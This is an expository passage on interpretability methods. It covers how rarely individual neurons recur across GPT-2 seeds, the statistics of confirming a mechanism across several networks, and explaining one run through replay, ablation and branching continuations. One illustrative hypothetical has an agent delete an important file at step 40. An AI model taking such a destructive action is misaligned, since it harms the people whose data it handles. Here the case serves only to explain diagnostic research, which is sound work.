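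Individual neurons recur much less often. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Wes Gurnee and colleagues compared five GPT-2 models trained from different seeds and found that only 1 to 5 per cent of neurons had counterparts that consistently responded to the same inputs. The other neurons may still take part in shared mechanisms, since different networks can spread the same feature over many neurons in different ways. Some networks may differ in more than how they spread features over neurons, as the image classifiers of Kwok and colleagues seemed to.

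An explanation based on a particular neuron will usually fail for a network trained from a different seed, while one based on an algorithm is more likely to hold. Checking whether an explanation holds across seeds takes several networks. If researchers find a mechanism in all of ten independently trained networks, they can be 95 per cent confident that at least 74 per cent of such networks have it, because if only 74 per cent did, the chance of finding it in all ten would be 0.74¹⁰, or about 5 per cent. Finding it in a single network gives a lower limit of only 5 per cent at the same confidence level.

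A mechanism that appears under only one random seed can still correctly explain what the network trained with that seed does. For example, if a company screens job applications with one trained network, a rejected applicant has no reason to care how a network with different weights would have decided.

### The case for explaining a single run

Unlike a neuroscientist studying a brain, someone explaining a failure in an artificial network can replay it exactly if the state, weights, seed and order of the arithmetic are on record. They can then stop the replay at any step, change one number and let it continue.

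Sometimes an unpredictable run has a short and complete explanation. For example, to explain why one of the eight texts about Richard Feynman said "New York City" instead of "Queens, New York", it is enough to know that the two continuations were nearly tied and that rounding tipped the choice. An investigator could confirm this by replaying the run with a different batch size. Nobody could have predicted the text without knowing what other users would send to the server, but that doesn't make the explanation any worse.

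In a network of neurons, an investigator can find the immediate causes of a spike by replaying the run, blocking one input at a time during the last few milliseconds, and seeing which blocks prevent the spike. Tracing the causes further back is less informative because, although each one is real, together they soon include the whole network. If each spike depended on ten earlier ones, and each of those on ten more, six steps would lead to a million spikes, as many as there are neurons in Izhikevich and Edelman's simulation.

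For a longer run, it helps to combine replay with repeated continuations from saved states, as in an ensemble test. Suppose an agent deletes an important file at step 40. If it deletes the file in 2 of 50 continuations from just before step 31 and in 45 of 50 from just after, then what happened at step 31 is a good explanation. Replacing that step with another plausible action would test the explanation further. This method can take hundreds of additional runs, but it still explains the original run because they all branch off from it.

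Such an explanation also meets Douglas's standard, because it makes a prediction that the investigator can check by restoring the state and changing the step.

The method needs a record that most users of a hosted model don't have. Setting a unit to a value it would never reach in normal use may also reveal little about normal behaviour, much as the handwritten sentences in *Thought Branches* revealed little about the model's own reasoning. And no single step will stand out if the probability rises a little at every step, as it did with the hidden hints.

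In other cases, the continuations from every earlier state split evenly between two outcomes, and only the last random draw or rounding error determines which one occurs. The investigator can then identify that draw or error and show by replay that a different one would have changed the outcome. There is no deeper reason why the run went one way rather than the other, though one can still ask why the two outcomes were so evenly split.
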